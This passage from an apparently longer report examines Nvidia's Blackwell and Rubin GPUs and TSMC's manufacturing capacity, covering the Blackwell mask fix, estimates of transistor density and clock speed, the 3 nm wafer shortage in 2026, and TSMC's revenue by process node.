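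The flaw also forced Nvidia to write down Blackwell material with low yields, which contributed to a fall in its gross margin from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter. According to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's quarterly filing, the provisions were $908 million, although that sum may include write-downs of other products.

In October 2024 Huang said that a design flaw had caused the low yield and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault". He had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with TSMC, Nvidia's only source of these chips, but his account is consistent with the fix, which was a mask change. Masks carry the customer's layout, so a company that changes one is normally correcting its own design rather than the foundry's process. None of this suggests that 4NP itself was defective.

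The location of the flaw is less certain. Capacity Media's *Nvidia fixes design flaw in its next-gen Blackwell GPU* places it in the processor die and says that TSMC found it. The packaging was also suspected. According to GuruFocus (2024), an analyst on the August call asked Huang whether Nvidia had also changed anything in the packaging, and Huang answered only about the mask.

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's packaging in which small silicon bridges connect neighbouring dies. Blackwell was the first Nvidia product packaged this way. Earlier Nvidia GPUs sat on a single large piece of silicon that carried the wiring between the dies.

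The two explanations can both be true. Masks also define a die's uppermost wiring and the contacts that join it to the package, so Nvidia could have changed a mask to make the die withstand packaging better. Nvidia has confirmed a design flaw and a change to a GPU mask, which is consistent with this possibility.

### Supply in 2024 and 2025

Kress said in August 2024 that demand for Blackwell was well above supply and would stay so into the next year, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) CFO says demand for Blackwell platforms well above supply* (2024). By November, Morgan Stanley was reporting that Nvidia had already sold its entire production for 2025. A year after the mask change, Fortune (2025) quoted Huang as saying that production of Blackwell Ultra was "ramping at full speed". S&P Global reports that Nvidia's inventory rose from $11 billion to $15 billion in that quarter, which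 executives attributed to the increase in production.

Each Blackwell GPU also takes up much more of TSMC's wafer and packaging capacity than an H100 does. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of this size, before any losses to defects. That is enough for 60 Hopper GPUs but only 30 Blackwells, which use two dies each. A full GB200 rack has 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, for a total of 162 very large 4NP dies, or nearly three wafers even if every die works. The package also grew, from one GPU die and five memory stacks in the H100 to two dies and eight stacks. Blackwell therefore put pressure on both wafer supply and packaging, whereas TSMC had said in 2023 that only packaging was short.

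Some of the additional wafers came from the United States. TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, began volume production of 4 nm chips in early 2025, at about 10,000 wafers per month, with a plan to reach 30,000. Apple was its first and largest customer, and the plant also made processors for AMD. In October 2025 TSMC started making Blackwell GPUs there. At 30 GPUs per wafer and perfect yield, 10,000 wafers a month would produce 300,000 Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia had to share the plant with Apple and AMD.

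TSMC had announced two advanced packaging plants for its Arizona site, but neither was operating by the end of 2025. The first Blackwell wafers from Phoenix therefore had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

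## Rubin and the move to 3 nanometres, 2026

Rubin, Blackwell's successor, is Nvidia's first data-centre GPU on a 3-nanometre process. Nvidia launched it on 5 January 2026, together with a new central processor called Vera. Like Blackwell, Rubin has two large dies. Nvidia no longer uses the N5 family for its newest data-centre chips, but TSMC still makes large numbers of older Nvidia designs on it.

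### Which 3 nm process Rubin uses

Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes the chip in detail but doesn't name its process. According to Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia prepares vera rubin for next ai wave*, Nvidia has said that Rubin and Vera use TSMC's 3 nm process family. That family includes N3E, the version most customers adopted first, and N3P, a refinement of it.

Several outsiders go further and name N3P. TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* states this as fact, while Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* lists the process as "TSMC N3P?". N3P is the most likely candidate because TSMC had it in volume production by the end of 2024, early enough for Rubin.

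It is also unclear whether Nvidia has a custom 3-nanometre process. Both "3NP" and "3PN" appear online. "3NP" would fit the pattern of 4NP, but the two spellings suggest that writers are guessing or miscopying. Nvidia's past practice doesn't settle the question, because Volta, Hopper and Blackwell had custom processes but Nvidia listed the A100's process simply as TSMC's N7.

### Production and first deployments

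Huang said at the January launch that Vera Rubin was already in full production, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers*. In May Nvidia announced that the platform was ramping into full production. Both statements could be true if Huang meant the chips and Nvidia meant complete systems in May, but "full production" is vague and Nvidia gave no volumes.

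Dell delivered a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs to the American cloud company CoreWeave in June, and CoreWeave was running it by September. Nscale, a British cloud company, installed the first one outside the United States in November. Press reports over the summer suggested that Rubin was late, which Nvidia denied. The delivery and installation dates fit Nvidia's plan to launch Rubin in the second half of 2026, but a few publicized racks are little evidence of how many Nvidia is shipping.

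### What N3 offers over N5

TSMC says N3E is 18% faster than N5 at the same power, or uses about a third less power at the same speed, and has about 1.6 times the logic density. N3P adds another 5% in speed, or saves another 5 to 10% in power, and makes a typical chip about 4% denser. N3P is therefore about 24% faster than N5, but Blackwell's 4NP is probably also better than N5. If 4NP matches N4P, which is 11% faster than N5, N3P would be only about 12% faster than 4NP.

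SRAM hardly benefits from the move. TSMC's dense memory cell takes up 0.021 µm² on N3E, the same as on N5. Part of the reason is that much of the shrink in logic comes from removing fins, and the transistors in a dense SRAM cell already have only one fin each. N5's dense logic cells have two fins per transistor, while N3E lets designers use one fin in alternate rows of cells. A memory cell also needs closely matched transistors, and smaller transistors have larger random differences. If the mismatch is too large, the cell can lose its bit when the chip reads it.

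Analogue circuits shrink little as well, so a whole chip gains much less than 1.6 times. Take a chip with 50% of its area in logic, 30% in SRAM and 20% in analogue circuits, and suppose that only the logic shrinks. The new area, as a fraction of the old, is

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8125.

The same transistors now fit in 81% of the area, so density rises by a factor of 1 / 0.8125, or about 1.23. N3P's extra 4% would raise that to 1.28.

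### Why Rubin gained 62% in transistors

Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.62 times Blackwell's 208 billion. Like Blackwell, Rubin uses two dies whose size is limited by the reticle. Shrinking Blackwell's circuits to fit 1.28 times as many in the same area would have given about 266 billion transistors, 70 billion fewer than Rubin has.

The transistor count excludes Vera, which has 227 billion transistors, and the memory stacks. Rubin has 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, which comes to about 2.3 trillion transistors at one per bit. The count may include silicon other than the two compute dies.

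valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, an unofficial Korean analysis, explains that Nvidia moved the circuits for NVLink and for the link to the central processor off the compute dies and onto separate small dies, or chiplets. It attributes the higher count partly to these chiplets. TechSpot also reports that Rubin is divided into chiplets, though without these details. Input/output circuits contain few transistors for their area, so the chiplets themselves probably contribute little to the extra 70 billion.

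The space the interfaces leave on the compute dies matters more, because Nvidia could fill it with dense logic. The effect can be estimated with the same rough densities as for N5 chips: 138 MTr/mm² for logic, 200 for SRAM and zero for analogue circuits. On N3E, logic density rises to about 221 MTr/mm².

| Chip | Logic | SRAM | Analogue | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 chip | 50% | 30% | 20% | 129 |
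| The same design, shrunk to N3E | 38% | 37% | 25% | 159 |
| New N3E design, same shares as on N5 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 170 |
| New N3E design, half the analogue area | 60% | 30% | 10% | 192 |
| New N3E design, no analogue circuits | 70% | 30% | 0% | 215 |

If all 336 billion transistors are on the two compute dies, and the dies total 1,600 to 1,716 mm², as Blackwell's do, Rubin's density is 196 to 210 MTr/mm². The fourth row, with N3P's additional 4%, comes to 200 MTr/mm². Rubin's transistor count therefore doesn't require a process denser than N3P, because a design with less SRAM and fewer interfaces relative to its logic can reach it.

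Nvidia's specifications are consistent with a larger share of logic. Rubin has 224 SMs, compared with Blackwell's 160, and its Tensor Cores process twice as much data per clock cycle. The chip's total transistor count divided by its number of SMs rose from 1.3 to 1.5 billion. However, HBM4 has twice as many data lines as Blackwell's memory, and those connections take up space, which would reduce the share of logic. The shares of logic, SRAM and interfaces are not public, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

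### How much of the speed came from the process

*Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, from Tom's Hardware, lists Rubin's training speed as 35 quadrillion operations per second in NVFP4, which is 3.5 times Blackwell's. NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Wider Tensor Cores account for a factor of 2 and the additional SMs for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for clock speed. The Korean analysis lists the same clock speed increase, from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz.

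This differs clearly from Blackwell, whose clock was only about 4% faster than Hopper's. The new process probably helped Rubin directly, though N3P's advantage over a process like N4P would account for only about half of a 25% increase. The rest would have to come from more power or changes to the circuits. As with Hopper, the process also helped indirectly, because the wider Tensor Cores and extra SMs would not have fitted on two dies of this size at Blackwell's density.

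For inference (running a finished model), Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second, 5 times Blackwell's figure. The extra factor of 1.43 over the training figure has no obvious connection to manufacturing and probably comes from what Nvidia calls adaptive compression, in which the GPU drops some intermediate values and skips the arithmetic on them.

The gains for whole systems are larger still. Nvidia says that in a test by CoreWeave, a Rubin rack running the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) per second per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. By TSMC's figures, N3P uses at most about 40% less power than plain N5 for the same work. Even if it saved that much over the older process, output per megawatt would rise only by a factor of 1.7. Most of the tenfold gain must come from other changes, such as faster memory, faster links between GPUs,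 and the new arithmetic.

### Too few N3 wafers

By its own account, TSMC was short only of packaging in 2023, but by 2026 it was also short of wafers. In April, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said capacity was tight, and a Bank of America analyst described a "severe undersupply" at 3 nm. Wei attributed the shortage to AI and high-performance computing.

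TSMC responded in April by announcing three more N3 fabs, although it does not normally add capacity to a process node once the node has reached its planned size. The first, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, is to start volume production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona later that year and one in Japan in 2028. By October it had added a fourth, also in Tainan and due to start in the first half of 2028, and brought the Arizona date forward slightly to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of that month's call.

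None of these fabs could produce anything in 2026, so TSMC had to get more wafers out of its existing plants, convert equipment from 5 nm to 3 nm, and shift work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines.

TSMC doesn't publish its N3 capacity, but supply-chain estimates for the second quarter range from 160,000 to 175,000 wafers per month. If a wafer holds about 60 reticle-sized dies and each Rubin GPU uses two, a tenth of 160,000 wafers would supply 480,000 GPUs a month at perfect yield. Vera processors and any N3 chiplets would need additional wafers.

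Nvidia came to N3 later than Apple and the phone-chip designer MediaTek, which were already using it when Nvidia's main AI chips were still on 4NP. Amazon Web Services also has a 3 nm AI chip, Trainium3. TSMC makes N3 chips for cars and connected devices too. It also uses N3 for the base dies that sit under some stacks of HBM, so an AI chip's memory can compete with its processor for the same wafers.

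Wei said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". TSMC has good reason to say this when all its customers are listening, and outsiders can't check the claim because the company doesn't publish how it divides its wafers among them.

Prices are just as hard to establish. In October 2025 heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reported that TSMC was expected to charge more. The company's gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4% a year later. TSMC has attributed the rise to lower costs, fuller use of its factories and, early in the year, a favourable exchange rate. Higher prices could also have contributed, but the margin alone is not enough to tell.

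In the second quarter of 2026, 3 nm made up 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and total revenue was $40.2 billion. Applying that share to the total gives $12.1 billion. Dividing this by three months of the estimated capacity gives a rough price of $23,000 to $25,000 per wafer, the accuracy of which depends on the capacity estimate. The true average is probably somewhat lower because total revenue also includes packaging and masks.

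### When N3 overtook the 5 nm category

TSMC reports its wafer revenue by node each quarter. The 5 nm category includes Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, as heise notes. The figures below come from TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2025 and its three earnings calls since April 2026, including the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The last two columns apply the wafer shares to total revenue, so their figures are slightly too high but still show the trend.

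| Quarter | Total revenue | 3 nm share | 5 nm share | 3 nm revenue | 5 nm revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 23% | 37% | $7.6 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 25% | 36% | $9.0 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 30% | 33% | $12.1 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 33% | 28% | $15.4 billion | $13.1 billion |

N3 overtook the 5 nm category in the third quarter of 2026. Rubin was ramping up at the time and presumably contributed, but TSMC doesn't break the figures down by customer. Its newer 2 nm process had already reached 8%.

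### What became of the 4N and 4NP lines

TSMC's 5 nm category includes Blackwell and the gaming chips on 4N, along with products from AMD and others. Its revenue was about 7% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but its share of total revenue fell as 3 nm revenue doubled. A price rise could hide a fall in the number of 5 nm wafers produced, but demand did not collapse.

Wei said in April that TSMC was converting 5 nm tools in Tainan to 3 nm, and the conversion was still going on in October. TSMC has not said how many tools it is converting or whether any of them had made 4N or 4NP wafers. The slight dip in 5 nm revenue in the third quarter could be an early effect of the conversion or normal variation.

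For now, TSMC makes Nvidia chips in Arizona only on older processes, because its second fab there will not start 3 nm production before the third quarter of 2027. Jon Peddie Research noted that neither Nvidia nor TSMC had said where TSMC makes Rubin. But the N3 fabs in Arizona and Japan are not yet running, so TSMC had to be making it in Taiwan in 2026. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The new money is for fabs at 2 nm and below and for advanced packaging.

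China is another source of demand for 4N. In December 2025 US President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, to approved customers there. At about 60 dies per wafer, each million H200s requires at least 17,000 wafers of 4N, plus packaging and memory. Nvidia's orders for these wafers depend on export and import decisions in Washington and Beijing as well as on its customers. If Nvidia cancels such an order, it could use the capacity for other chips in the N5 family. Rubin needs a different process, so TSMC would have to convert the equipment before using it for Rubin.
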